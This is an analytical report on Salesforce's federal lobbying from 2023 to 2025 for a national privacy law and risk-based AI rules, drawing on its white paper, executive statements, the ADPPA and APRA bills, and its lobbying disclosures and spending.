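# Salesforce's lobbying for risk-based federal AI rules and a US privacy law, 2023–2025

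## Salesforce's business and the laws Washington was debating

Salesforce is an American software company based in San Francisco. Its main product is customer relationship management software, which organisations use to store their contacts, sales records, support requests and marketing lists. Between 2023 and 2025 the company lobbied the federal government for a comprehensive national privacy law. It also lobbied for AI rules that are stricter for riskier uses and that treat AI sold to businesses differently from AI offered to the public. Congress had passed neither by the end of 2025.

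### What Salesforce sells, and whose data it holds

Salesforce sells subscriptions to organisations such as banks, retailers, hospitals, charities and government agencies, which put their own records into its systems. It also owns Slack, the workplace messaging service, and since late 2024 it has sold Agentforce, which customers use to build AI agents that answer queries or carry out tasks. In its annual report for fiscal 2026, Salesforce put Agentforce's annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its running subscriptions, at $800 million, up 169% in a year. Data 360, which combines a customer's scattered data so that agents can use it, took in 112 trillion records over the same period. By the second quarter of fiscal 2027, Salesforce was reporting nearly $3.9 billion a year for Agentforce and Data 360 combined. The AI business was therefore small when the lobbying began, but had become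 a large part of the company's pitch to investors by the time Congress was debating state AI laws.

Nearly all of this is enterprise AI, which a company sells to organisations under contract for their own tasks, usually on their own data. Consumer AI is offered directly to the public, usually as a general chatbot that anyone can open in a browser.

Most people whose data is in Salesforce's systems have never dealt with Salesforce. They booked a hotel room or complained to a phone company, which stored the record there. Privacy law calls the hotel or phone company the controller, because it decides why and how to use the data, and Salesforce the processor, because it handles the data on the controller's instructions. Salesforce's own documents follow the same division. The rules that Salesforce (2026) applies under European law to data moving between its offices cover transfers made "on behalf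 of Customers and under their instructions", and its *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) adds terms on personal data to customers' software contracts.

Salesforce is usually a processor, but it is a controller for some data. Its *Privacy Statement* page lists one set of documents for data it protects as a processor and another for data it protects as a controller. According to ConductAtlas' *Salesforce Privacy Statement*, an outside analysis of the company's terms, the data it handles as a controller includes the details of website visitors and people who attend its events.

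The division matters commercially because every privacy law has to settle who is responsible for what. Suppose a retailer uses Salesforce to send marketing emails to people who never agreed to receive them. If the law requires the controller to obtain consent, liability falls mostly on the retailer. If the law requires both companies to obtain it, Salesforce becomes answerable for the choices of all its customers, to people it has no contact with. It would have to police what customers do with their data or build the cost of lawsuits into its prices.

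Salesforce has other commercial interests at stake too. It earns most of its money from subscriptions, so strict limits on targeted advertising threaten it less directly than they threaten Google or Meta, although it does sell marketing software. Its customers are the controllers, and a law that makes customer data expensive to hold could put some of them off buying, or could lead them to buy software that helps them comply. Designing a product around one national rule is also cheaper than designing it around twenty state ones. A reader should therefore expect a company in this position to favour a national law with a clear line between controllers and processors, whatever its executives believe about privacy. That does not make the company's positions wrong, and there is a good case for putting the duty to obtain consent on the organisation that deals directly with the person.

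### Risk, roles and preemption

Risk-based regulation imposes more duties on uses of AI that could do more harm, instead of applying equally to all AI. For example, a 2022 privacy bill would have required companies to assess algorithms that posed a "consequential risk of harm" to consumers, according to ITIF's *Comparing Recent Federal Data Privacy Bills* (2026). ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that wants federal privacy law to replace state law. Supporting the risk-based principle commits a company to little until a law specifies which uses count as risky and what their makers or users must do, so a company can support the principle and still oppose most ways of carrying it out.

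AI policy also distinguishes between developers, who build an AI system, and deployers, who use it on people. If Salesforce sells a bank an agent and the bank uses it to screen loan applicants, Salesforce is the developer and the bank is the deployer. The distinction is less clear when the agent runs on a third company's language model, because two firms have then each built part of the system. Still, a business software company has much the same reason to care about this distinction as the one between controllers and processors. The customer chooses the use, and the company would prefer that the customer bear the duties tied to it.

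Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In June 2026, for example, a bipartisan group in the House proposed an AI framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A federal ban on states making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years is usually called a moratorium. Preemption can be total or partial, and much of the dispute is over the exceptions. States can go further than a federal law that sets only a floor, but not one that sets a ceiling.

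### The privacy gap

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of data, such as health records, school records, credit reports and information that websites collect from children under 13. None of these statutes covers an ordinary retailer's customer file, and some states have passed their own broader laws. In August 2022 the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022) listed five states with comprehensive privacy laws: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia. By April 2026 there were 21, according to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *SECURE Data Act* (2026). A news agency report that June, *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), gave 22. The counts may differ because another state had passed a law or because the sources define "comprehensive"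 differently.

Each new state privacy law strengthens the complaint about a patchwork, which helps the case for a national law. It also gives another state reason to oppose preemption, because its residents would lose protections and its government would have a law to defend. A preemption clause would have displaced comprehensive privacy laws in five states in 2022 and would displace them in more than twenty in 2026.

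### The ADPPA, 2022

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closer to passage than any earlier comprehensive privacy bill. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on July 20, 2022. Its basic rule, data minimisation, would have let an organisation collect and use only the data it reasonably needed to provide the service a person had asked for, unless one of seventeen listed purposes applied. People would have gained rights to see, correct and delete their data, and organisations would have needed explicit consent before passing sensitive data to a third party. The largest holders of data would have had to send assessments of their algorithms to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency.

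The bill called processors, the companies that use data on behalf of others, "service providers". It set different requirements for them than for the organisations they serve, so it already contained the distinction that Salesforce's position depends on.

The ADPPA's sponsors had reached a compromise on state law and private lawsuits, two issues that had blocked earlier attempts, according to the Congressional Research Service. Republicans generally wanted a single national standard, while Democrats generally wanted people to be able to sue companies themselves (a private right of action). The bill would have preempted state laws covering the same ground, except for sixteen categories of laws and some named statutes, such as Illinois's law on biometric data. Individuals could have sued in federal court, but only from two years after enactment, and only after notifying the FTC or their state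 attorney general.

The bargain satisfied the committee but not two powerful Democrats. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said the bill had "major enforcement holes". Then Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House and a Californian, said the bill should not override California's law. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) called her opposition a potential death knell. Pelosi controlled the House schedule. She would not hold a vote on the bill in its current form, according to *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* by the IAPP, the professional association for people who work in privacy. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

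### The APRA, 2024

In April 2024, Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, proposed a draft called the American Privacy Rights Act. It borrowed heavily from the ADPPA, with a similar minimisation rule and individual rights, and it again combined preemption with private lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) describes how the two bills differed. The new draft would have let people sue as soon as it took effect, without the ADPPA's two-year wait. It no longer exempted the Illinois biometric law by name, although it let plaintiffs in certain cases claim the remedies that Illinois and California law provide. It also let people opt out of certain uses of algorithms.

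For a company like Salesforce, the most important part is section 111, on service providers. In the text published by the federal government's GovInfo service, a service provider must follow its customer's instructions and use the data only as far as the contracted service requires. It must help the customer answer requests from individuals, submit to an assessment at least once a year, and delete or return the data when the contract ends. It must stop handling data if it actually knows that the customer has broken the law in relation to that data. In return, a service provider that complies with the law itself is not liable for its customer's violations.

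Service providers would not have been immune from lawsuits. Section 117 of the bill would have let individuals sue them, as well as the organisations they serve, for breaches of listed provisions. The list included the duty to take reasonable care in choosing a subcontractor, but not the duty to follow a customer's instructions, which only regulators could have enforced. Contracts would also have had to bar a service provider from combining one customer's data with another's, except for certain permitted purposes. That clause might have restricted companies that hoped to improve their AI by pooling customers' records. Service providers that met the bill's definition of a large data holder would also have had to give the FTC a yearly certification signed by the chief executive. Salesforce's revenue is many times the definition's $250 million threshold, but the definition also had thresholds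 for the amount of data.

California's privacy agency and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the preemption clause for opposite reasons. The agency argued that Congress should set minimum protections and leave states free to add to them. The Chamber thought the clause preempted too little state law, and it also objected to the private lawsuits. At least one large technology company, Microsoft, supported the draft.

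In June 2024, the committee's leaders cut provisions from the bill to win over Republicans. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *House Lawmakers Pull Comprehensive Privacy Markup*, the new version dropped the civil rights provisions and the right to opt out of consequential decisions made with algorithms. It kept the private right of action, which still drew opposition. On June 27, a Republican staff member canceled the markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, as members were arriving. IAPP's *American Privacy Rights Act markup canceled, next US House steps uncertain* attributes the collapse largely to friction between McMorris Rodgers and the House Republican leadership. The evening before, Majority Leader Steve Scalise had discussed his objections with the committee's Republicans at a meeting that did not include McMorris Rodgers, their chair. The bill expired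 with that Congress in January 2025.

A Democratic Speaker stopped the ADPPA because it preempted too much state law, and Republican leaders stopped the APRA largely because it let people sue. Throughout these years, a company could truthfully say it supported a comprehensive federal privacy law without taking a position on either issue.

### Privacy legislation in 2026

House Republicans dropped the bargain in their next attempt, the SECURE Data Act, released on April 22, 2026. The bill would preempt state privacy laws in full and contains no private right of action. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce it. It also adopts the looser data minimisation standard found in most state laws. ITIF welcomed it as a vast improvement on the earlier bills. Kerry (2026), in *Springtime in Washington means it’s time for another round*, judged that it deepened the divisions a bill must bridge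 to pass. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, describes the bill in its *Testimony on H.R. 8413, the SECURE Data Act* as a national ceiling set below the weakest state law.

A House subcommittee held a hearing on the bill on June 3. The witnesses included Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association to which Salesforce belongs, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). That hearing appears to be the last formal step the bill had taken by early December 2026. In September a House subcommittee advanced a narrower Republican bill on parental consent, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026). No comprehensive federal privacy bill had become law.

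### The evidence on Salesforce's lobbying

Public information about Salesforce's part in these debates comes from its own statements, its lobbying disclosure reports and the activity of its trade associations. The statements show the company's public message, which may differ from what its lobbyists asked for in private. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires quarterly reports of spending, issues, lobbyists and the bodies they contacted. These reports can list a bill, but they rarely show whether the company wanted it to pass, change or fail. Trade associations take sides openly, but they speak for many members, so their letters are weak evidence of what any one member wanted.

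## What Salesforce and its executives asked for

Salesforce asked for a national privacy law before it asked for AI rules. Marc Benioff, its chief executive, called for one in a 2018 article for Politico, and by 2023 the company was describing such a law as a foundation for regulating AI. It set out what it wanted from AI rules in a series of statements, the most detailed of which is a white paper from May 2024.

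### Privacy law, 2023

In February 2023, Salesforce (2023) published an interview with Hugh Gamble, its vice president for federal government affairs, and Ed Britan, its head of global privacy. Gamble said the company had championed the ADPPA, which had lapsed the month before. He argued that without a federal law, states would keep writing their own and companies would have to comply with each. He also said the bill's provisions on assessing algorithms would have helped govern products such as ChatGPT, and that the lack of rules might deter "responsible, risk sensitive customers" from adopting AI. Salesforce sells to those customers, so it stood to gain from a law that reassured them.

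Britan said in the same interview that laws and market pressure were phasing out advertising based on third-party data. He recommended Salesforce's Data Cloud, since renamed Data 360, for using data that companies collect themselves. Two months later, in testimony to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on April 27, he asked Congress to encourage the same practice and called privacy a fundamental human right (Britan, 2023, *Written Testimony of Edward Britan*). He asked for extra protection for sensitive data, a ban on using personal information to discriminate, and a clear line between controllers and processors. He also wanted the law to require companies to assess their data sets for bias where the risk of harm is high, because discriminatory training data produces discriminatory results. He did not say whether the company that builds an AI system or the one that uses it should have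 that duty.

In its written testimony, Salesforce welcomed strong state privacy laws but said that a person's privacy should not depend on a ZIP code. Kelly Armstrong, a Republican from North Dakota, asked whether the company wanted Congress to override those state laws, which the testimony had left unclear. According to the House transcript, Britan replied that the ADPPA's compromise on preemption "seemed reasonable" and that Salesforce would support it if a federal law required it. He later told another member that the compromise could not be one that "sets no level of preemption". Salesforce therefore wanted some preemption and would accept the ADPPA's exceptions.

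Salesforce's view of private lawsuits is less clear. Britan's written testimony does not mention them, and two members who raised the subject questioned a witness for app developers instead. Britan endorsed the ADPPA as a whole and so, by implication, its limited right to sue, but he noted that every stakeholder would like to change something in it.

Members also asked Britan about AI. One described a Snapchat chatbot used mainly by teenagers and asked how to protect their privacy. Britan answered that a comprehensive privacy law was the best way to ensure responsible chatbots, and that he could not judge the value of children's data because Salesforce sells entirely to businesses. On data minimisation, he said companies should stop thinking of data as an asset and see it as "a potential liability". Salesforce sells software for storing and analysing data, so this advice runs somewhat against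 its interests and is better evidence of sincerity than most of the testimony.

### AI rules, 2023

In July 2023, Salesforce (2023) published a statement by Eric Loeb, one of its executives, supporting "tailored, risk-based AI regulation". Loeb wanted regulators to focus on uses with legal, financial or ethical consequences that could seriously harm people. He said a chatbot that teaches students to cook should face less oversight than a tool that helps doctors diagnose patients. He also said developers of generative AI should be accountable for how they train their models and on what data, and deployers should set rules for how people use those models. He asked for privacy laws, for people to be told when they are dealing with a machine, and for regulators to check whether existing law covers a problem before they write new rules. He accepted impact assessments for high-risk systems and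 said that licences "can serve a useful role" if regulators scale them to risk.

Loeb named no American AI bill that Salesforce supported, but according to Tech Monitor, he commended Europe's draft AI Act and thought its design would let it adapt as the technology changed. Salesforce was therefore willing to back a binding law in Europe, at least in outline, when US federal AI policy consisted of little more than voluntary promises.

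Salesforce also said that such promises would not be enough. In *AI Regulation*, a September 2023 piece for the British trade association techUK, the company wrote that "we cannot expect all companies to voluntarily follow ethical guidelines". The same month it joined the White House's voluntary AI commitments. In a policy paper on AI agents, Salesforce (2025) mentions a 2024 progress report on those commitments and its signing of two other voluntary schemes, the EU's AI Pact and a Canadian code of conduct. According to its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company had run 21 red-teaming exercises by September 2024, 19 of them internal. In these exercises, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

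### What executives expected from Congress in 2024

In early 2024, Paula Goldman, Salesforce's chief ethical and humane use officer, said at a trade show in Barcelona that Senate discussions showed bipartisan agreement on the need for AI regulation, according to VCPost's *Salesforce's Chief Ethical Officer Optimistic About US AI Regulation* (2024).

Gamble was more guarded in an April interview for Computer Weekly's *Education will be key to good AI regulation*. He called President Biden's executive order on AI a great first step, but it bound only federal agencies, so Congress would have to act before any rules reached private companies. He was waiting for a Senate white paper to show how Congress saw the issue. He expected disagreements to come "in places we don't expect them" and noted that a bill would need 60 votes in the Senate. The reporter found people in the corridors of Salesforce's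 Washington event less hopeful than the company was on the record, and their doubts proved correct.

Gamble said in the interview that his team had spent a year teaching members of Congress the difference between enterprise and consumer technology. He wanted to avoid "collateral damage" to companies like Salesforce if a scandal, such as a deepfake during the 2024 election, led to hasty legislation. He also said that if lawmakers adopted a risk-based framework, "we're going to clear the hurdles they put out there". Salesforce was asking for standards that it already expected to meet. A careful company has good reason to want its own standards applied to everyone, but such a law would also cost it little and might cost less careful rivals much more.

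Salesforce still treated privacy as the starting point. In July, Kathy Baxter, the company's principal AI ethicist, told Tech Brew (2024), "If you don't have data ethics, you can't have AI ethics."

### The white paper

Salesforce published *Shaping the Future: A Policy Framework for Trusted Enterprise AI* on May 20, 2024. It argues that policymakers had focused on a few aspects of AI and neglected the kind that businesses buy. The launch post, Salesforce's *Enterprise AI Needs a Nuanced Policy Approach* (2024), gives five differences between the two:

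- **Users.** Developers design enterprise AI for business settings, while anyone can use consumer AI.
- **Context.** A sales or support tool does a narrow job with limited inputs and outputs. A consumer chatbot takes almost any request, so people can misuse it in more ways.
- **Data.** Enterprise systems usually work from curated data that the customer supplies, which reduces invented answers. Consumer systems draw on a wider range of sources.
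- **Privacy, security and accuracy.** Suppliers of enterprise AI have a commercial incentive to offer strong safeguards, because their reputation depends on them.
- **Contracts.** Business customers can negotiate terms and review them regularly. Consumers can only accept the terms of service.

Salesforce also says in the white paper that enterprise suppliers generally do not make money from their customers' data. These claims are plausible generalisations, but Salesforce gives no figures comparing how often the two kinds of AI go wrong or how much harm they do.

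Salesforce then makes recommendations to policymakers in five areas:

1. **Roles.** Laws should define developers, deployers and distributors narrowly. A distributor builds someone else's AI system into its own product without substantially changing it.
2. **Risk.** Laws should define high-risk AI narrowly. The list covers critical infrastructure, automated decisions on eligibility for credit, jobs, education or public assistance, government decisions such as policing and asylum, threats to democracy, and human rights violations.
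3. **Transparency.** Each role should have its own duties to document, disclose and explain.
4. **Data.** Congress and other legislatures should pass comprehensive privacy laws. Companies should keep personal data only as long as they need it and be clear about what they do with it.
5. **International rules.** Governments should align their AI rules and let data flow across borders with safeguards.

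In April 2025 the company sent staff at the German parliament links to the white paper and to its later paper on AI agents. In the agents paper, Salesforce kept the same principles but now urged policymakers to "think beyond regulating how AI is built and used" and to promote adoption. It proposed public funds to help businesses adopt AI, more flexible government purchasing rules, and chief AI officers who would advocate an "AI-first" approach to public administration. Salesforce sells to governments, so these measures would enlarge its market.

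### How the proposal would treat a bank and its loan applicants

Suppose a bank buys an Agentforce agent to answer customers' questions on its website and to sort loan applications so that staff see the most promising first. Under the white paper's definitions, Salesforce is the developer and the bank is the deployer. If the agent runs on another company's language model, Salesforce may also count as a distributor of that model. Salesforce would then have to tell both the bank and the model's developer how it handles data.

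Answering routine questions is a low-risk use, so the bank would mainly have to tell customers they are talking to a machine when this is not obvious. Loans are different because credit eligibility is on the high-risk list. If the sorting counts as high-risk, the duties divide as follows.

| Duty in the white paper | Salesforce | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Gives the bank model cards (summaries of how a model works and its limits) and a guide to proper use | Tells users how to use the system properly and sets clear terms |
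| Assessment | None | Assesses the model |
| Human control | None | Has a person make the final decision |
| Notice | None | Tells applicants that AI is processing their data, and publishes how the model reaches decisions |
| Data retention | Publishes what it keeps, why, and when it deletes it | The same |

Under the white paper's recommendations, the bank would have nearly all the duties to the applicant, while Salesforce would mostly have to give the bank documentation. The agents paper adds a little to Salesforce's responsibilities by suggesting that the platform provider may be best placed to recommend and evaluate responsible configurations. The July 2023 statement had gone further, saying that developers should be accountable for how they train their models and that licences might have a role. Salesforce left both points out of the white paper's recommendations.

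It is also unclear whether the high-risk duties would apply. The list covers "automated determinations of eligibility", but this agent only sorts applications. A loan officer makes each final decision, as Salesforce recommends and its acceptable use policy appears to require. If 300 people apply and the officer has time to read only 100 files, the agent has in effect turned down the other 200, though nobody has made a determination about them. Salesforce wants a narrow definition of high risk, and on a narrow reading those 200 applicants would not be entitled to notice or a human decision.

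The loan agent meets all of Salesforce's tests for enterprise AI, because a business bought it under a negotiated contract, for a narrow task, to run on the business's own data. None of this protects the applicant, who did not negotiate the contract, cannot audit the system and may not know it exists. The bank's records may be carefully curated and still reflect past discrimination, the problem Britan described to Congress. Salesforce evidently knows this can happen in business software, because its products warn users when sorting people by ZIP code could introduce bias. Someone whose mortgage application an enterprise system has ranked last is at far greater risk than someone who asks a consumer chatbot for a recipe.

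### Does the enterprise distinction hold up?

Salesforce's list of high-risk uses includes several decisions that organisations make about people, often with software bought from a supplier, such as those on lending, hiring, school admissions and public assistance. A law that followed the list would therefore put some enterprise AI among the most heavily regulated. Yet Salesforce also tells policymakers that products such as Agentforce are "generally lower risk than consumer-facing AI technologies". Both claims can be true, because most business uses are routine. But a lawmaker who considers only the second might exempt enterprise products used for high-risk decisions such as lending.

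Salesforce's best answer is that it has not asked for an exemption. Its list of high-risk uses includes automated credit decisions, whoever supplied the software. It argues that duties should depend on how much information and control a company has, and that a bank has more of both than its software supplier because it chooses the use, holds the applicant's file and already answers to financial regulators. Salesforce also warns that if AI laws made processors monitor or modify their customers' data, more companies would have access to personal information and attackers would have more ways to get it.

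That is a good argument against making Salesforce search the bank's files, but a weaker one against making it test its own product for discrimination before selling it, which it could do without those files. Many banks might use the same agent, and Salesforce is better placed than any one of them to notice a flaw that affects applicants at all of them. The case for dividing duties between developers and deployers is sound, but it does not depend on the enterprise label, which adds little once a law lists the high-risk uses.

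Salesforce made the same case in Britain, where Zahra Bahrololoumi, its chief executive for the UK and Ireland, called in October 2024 for rules that distinguish enterprise from consumer AI (Allen, 2024, *Salesforce Executive Emphasizes the Need for AI Governance Legislation in the UK*). A government spokesperson said the government's rules would target the most powerful AI models instead of all uses of AI, according to Invezz (2024), which suggested this could spare companies like Salesforce. If so, they would be spared because they had not built the most powerful models, not because they sell to businesses.

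### Marc Benioff on regulation and liability

Benioff's remarks in 2026 were much blunter than the company's policy papers. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he said AI models had become "suicide coaches" and called for more regulation, Quartz reported. He compared AI to social media, which he said had been "fully unregulated", according to Tech.co's *Salesforce CEO*.

Marc Benioff's main target, according to Fortune (2026), was Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. In comments carried by Enterprise AI World's *Calls for AI Regulation are Heard at the World Economic Forum*, he said technology companies hate every regulation except that one: "They love Section 230, which basically says they're not responsible."

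These statements fit the company's position well. The harms Benioff described came from consumer chatbots, which Salesforce does not sell, and the burden of narrowing Section 230 would probably fall mostly on consumer platforms. Morgan noted in *Why Did Marc Benioff Call LLMs 'Suicide Coaches'?* that Benioff spoke while Salesforce was aggressively promoting its own AI agents and tightening limits on their autonomy.

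Benioff had called for regulation in January, but by September he was less willing to do so. In an interview during Salesforce's annual conference, he declined to say whether governments should regulate AI companies (Herrera, 2026, *Salesforce's Marc Benioff to AI industry*). He said that responsibility lay largely with the companies that make AI, some of which Salesforce invests in, and that product liability law could hold them to account, as it does carmakers when a vehicle malfunctions. He did not say that liability was better than regulation. In 2023, his company had written that voluntary ethics would not be enough.

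Product liability also fits awkwardly with the white paper. The white paper's duties would apply before anyone is hurt, whereas a liability claim comes afterwards, although fear of a claim can make a company careful in advance. The carmaker comparison also makes the manufacturer responsible. If it applied to the bank's loan agent, an applicant turned down because of a defect might have a claim against Salesforce, whereas the white paper gives most of the duties to the bank. Benioff was probably thinking of the companies that build the most advanced models, and a conversation in the street is weaker evidence of company policy than a published paper. But if he also meant business software, he was accepting a responsibility that his policy staff had asked lawmakers to place mainly on customers.

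## What the lobbying disclosures record

Salesforce's federal lobbying reports show that it lobbied on AI and privacy every year from 2023 to 2025. Its clearest statement of a position in these reports was about privacy, in April 2026, and it wrote nothing as direct about AI.

### What the form asks for

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, an organisation that employs lobbyists files a quarterly report with the Senate and the House. The report gives one estimate of the organisation's total lobbying expenses, to the nearest $10,000, and lists issues, lobbyists and contacts separately for each general issue area, such as taxation or immigration. Outside lobbying firms report the fees they earned from each client in their own filings.

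The form has no line for whether the organisation supported or opposed a bill, which members or officials the lobbyists met, or what they asked for. A company that opposed a bill could therefore file the same quarterly report as one that supported it.

AI lobbying is especially hard to trace because the disclosure form has no issue area for it. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that filers choose another area and mention AI in a text box. Salesforce reports its AI lobbying under the computer industry, while Akin Gump, one of its outside firms, reports its AI work for Salesforce under science and technology. Searching for "artificial intelligence" finds both but misses filers who described similar work in other words.

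Much of a company's advocacy never has to appear in lobbying disclosures, because the Act does not treat congressional hearing testimony or material published for everyone as a lobbying contact. Salesforce's *Lobbying Report* (2023), signed that July, covers the quarter in which Ed Britan testified about privacy. It lists Joel Elliott, Charles McCray III and Hugh Gamble as lobbyists, but not Britan.

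### General topics in 2023, named bills in 2024

In the July 2023 report, Salesforce listed "General Artificial Intelligence Policy" and the ADPPA, along with bills on app stores and manipulative website design. Its lobbyists had contacted both houses of Congress, the White House Office and the Vice President. The ADPPA had lapsed six months earlier, so Salesforce was presumably pressing for a new version or using the name as shorthand for privacy legislation. The ADPPA and AI policy each appear twice, so the list seems not to have been edited closely, which is a reason not to read much into small changes of wording between reports.

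The entries for 2024 are more specific. Salesforce's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers a quarter of 2024 despite its date, lists the APRA and four Senate bills on AI:

- **S.4178, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act**, would have given a federal AI safety institute a basis in law and had it develop voluntary standards and tests.
- **S.3312, the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act**, would have required reports on AI used for important decisions about people, and imposed stricter duties on the most critical systems.
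- **S.3897, the Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act**, would have had the federal election agency write voluntary guidelines on AI for election offices.
- **S.4230, the Secure A.I. Act**, would have extended the government's tracking of software vulnerabilities to AI and created a database of AI security incidents.

None of the four AI bills became law. All of them would have assigned work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Salesforce reported contacting both NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department. It also reported contacting the White House Office, the National Economic Council, the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Council of Economic Advisers. Eight minutes after signing that report, Salesforce signed another for 2024, listing the same four AI bills and the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA). For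 those issues, it reported contacting only Congress, the Commerce Department and NIST.

Of the four bills, S.3312 comes closest to the rules Salesforce publicly sought. It placed stricter duties on higher-risk uses of AI and distinguished developers from deployers. For example, a bank that used AI to decide loan applications would have had to report on the system to the Commerce Department. Salesforce may have supported the bill, but companies also lobby to narrow bills they broadly like, and Salesforce had asked for a narrow definition of high risk in its white paper.

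### Broader wording in 2025 and a stated position in 2026

By 2025 the APRA had expired and Salesforce's entries had become general again. Salesforce's *Lobbying Report* (2025), signed on April 18, lists a "Federal Consumer Data Privacy Standard" and the development of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy. The July report added agentic AI, the kind of product Salesforce sells as Agentforce, and listed the Office of Science and Technology Policy among the bodies the company had contacted. It listed H.R. 1 only under taxation, although that tax and spending bill for a time contained the proposed moratorium on state AI laws.

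In its first report for 2026, *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed on April 20, Salesforce says its work included "advocating in favor of a federal privacy law". This is consistent with what its executives had said since 2023. The statement does not specify whether the law should override state laws or let people sue. It also isn't evidence that Salesforce supported the SECURE Data Act, which House Republicans released two days after the report was signed.

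For AI, the same report lists "risk evaluation/accountability, workforce development and trust". This is the closest entry in the six reports to the company's case for risk-based regulation, but it does not include what Salesforce wanted done about these topics. None of the six reports mentions preemption or the difference between enterprise and consumer AI.

Salesforce could have disclosed more. The form allows a company to state its position but does not require it, and Salesforce stated positions on other subjects. In several reports it said it wanted to "increase access to high-skilled immigration" and was advocating investment in the government's computer systems. Those are easy positions for a technology company to put in writing, but a position on a particular AI bill could annoy the bill's sponsors or opponents, and Salesforce had little to gain from recording one.

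### Spending on lobbyists

Salesforce spent $3.88 million on in-house lobbying in 2025, according to Legis1 (2026), a service that summarises lobbying filings. The quarterly amounts were $980,000, $1,390,000, $760,000 and $750,000. Legis1 gives no annual totals for 2023 or 2024, so its figures cannot show whether the company spent more as Congress turned to AI. The figures are also provisional, because Salesforce later amended many of its reports.

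No one can work out from the reports how much of this money went on AI or privacy. Each report gives one total for everything. The July 2025 report, for example, covers three issue areas:

| Issue area | What Salesforce listed |
|---|---|
| Computer industry | AI, privacy, government computer systems and a bill on app stores |
| Taxation | H.R. 1 and the tax treatment of research spending |
| Trade | Export controls, limits on investment abroad and a bill on remote access to restricted technology |

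Congress.wiki, a website that compiles lobbying data, ranks issues by dividing each filing's amount evenly among the issues it lists. That method would assign about $463,000 to each of these three areas, regardless of how the lobbyists divided their time. Other reports also cover immigration, and the July 2023 report includes forestry bills.

Salesforce's lobbying spending rose by 42% from the first quarter of 2025 to the second, then fell by almost half in the third. That spring, Congress was debating a bill that included both a moratorium on state AI laws and a change to how companies deduct research costs. The tax change explains the rise at least as well as the moratorium does. It was valuable to software companies, Salesforce had lobbied on the issue for years, and it is the only part of the bill that Salesforce listed.

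### Outside firms

Legis1 has published conflicting accounts of who lobbies for Salesforce. One article lists six outside firms: Akin Gump, Invariant, Crossroads Strategies, Franklin Square Group, Bridge Public Affairs and Moran Global Strategies. Another, *Salesforce Amends First Quarter Lobbying Disclosure, Spending $1.22M* (2026), states that the company does all its lobbying in-house.

Official records show that the second article is wrong. Akin Gump (2025) reported $60,000 in income from Salesforce for the third quarter of 2025. Two of its lobbyists worked on AI, privacy and data security, and two others on research expensing and tax reform. According to the filing, Salesforce became a client in March 2021. Akin Gump was therefore working for Salesforce when it published its account of the APRA's canceled markup, and was not a neutral source on privacy legislation.

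The lobbying firm Invariant has reported about $320,000 from Salesforce across recent filings, according to Congress.wiki. Its work included AI policy and monitoring the APRA. According to ProPublica, the firm's registration listed its subject only as "Customer relationship management (CRM) platforms", with no mention of AI or privacy. A newer registration by Checkmate Government Relations lists AI, cybersecurity and software, but Congress.wiki shows no spending for it yet.

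Outside firms' filings can cover as wide a mix of issues as Salesforce's own. Over several years, one firm reported lobbying for Salesforce on bills including farm spending bills, an immigration bill, defence appropriations and Maria Cantwell's earlier privacy bill, the Consumer Online Privacy Rights Act, according to ProPublica.

The $3.88 million should already include these firms' fees, so adding them would count them twice. An organisation that reports its own lobbying expenses is supposed to include what it pays outside firms. Akin Gump's $60,000, for example, should be part of the $760,000 that Salesforce reported for that quarter.

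### The amendments of April 2026

The two reports for 2024 were signed on April 20, 2026. Reports are due 20 days after a quarter ends, so the last one for 2024 was due in January 2025, and these two are almost certainly amendments to earlier filings. Congress.wiki lists ten amended in-house reports, including two full sets of quarterly reports, probably for 2024 and 2025.

It is unclear why Salesforce amended so many reports at once. The form has a box to mark a report as an amendment but no space to explain it. The two 2024 reports differ, and one lists more White House bodies, but they appear to cover different quarters, so the differences do not explain the amendments. The corrections may concern issues, contacts, amounts or some mixture. Legis1 labels the $980,000 for early 2025 as coming from the "original report", which suggests that amounts may have changed. If Salesforce changed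 its other 2025 amounts as well, the true total for the year is not $3.88 million.

An amendment replaces the earlier version of a report, so adding the two together counts the same spending twice. Legis1 made this error when it gave spending for the first quarter of 2026 as $2.27 million, the sum of $1.05 million in the original report and $1.22 million in an amendment. Its other article describes a different amendment for the same quarter, of $1.01 million.

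The error grows over a longer period. Legis1 counted 14 disclosures worth $14.41 million in the year to April 30, 2026. The four ordinary reports from that year total $3.95 million. Congress.wiki lists ten amendments, the same number as the remaining disclosures, so Legis1's total is probably more than three times what Salesforce spent.

### How Salesforce compares

Even if the 2025 total needs correcting, Salesforce spent much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, found that eight technology companies spent $71 million on federal lobbying that year. Salesforce reported spending about a twentieth of that.

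| Company | Federal lobbying in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62 million |
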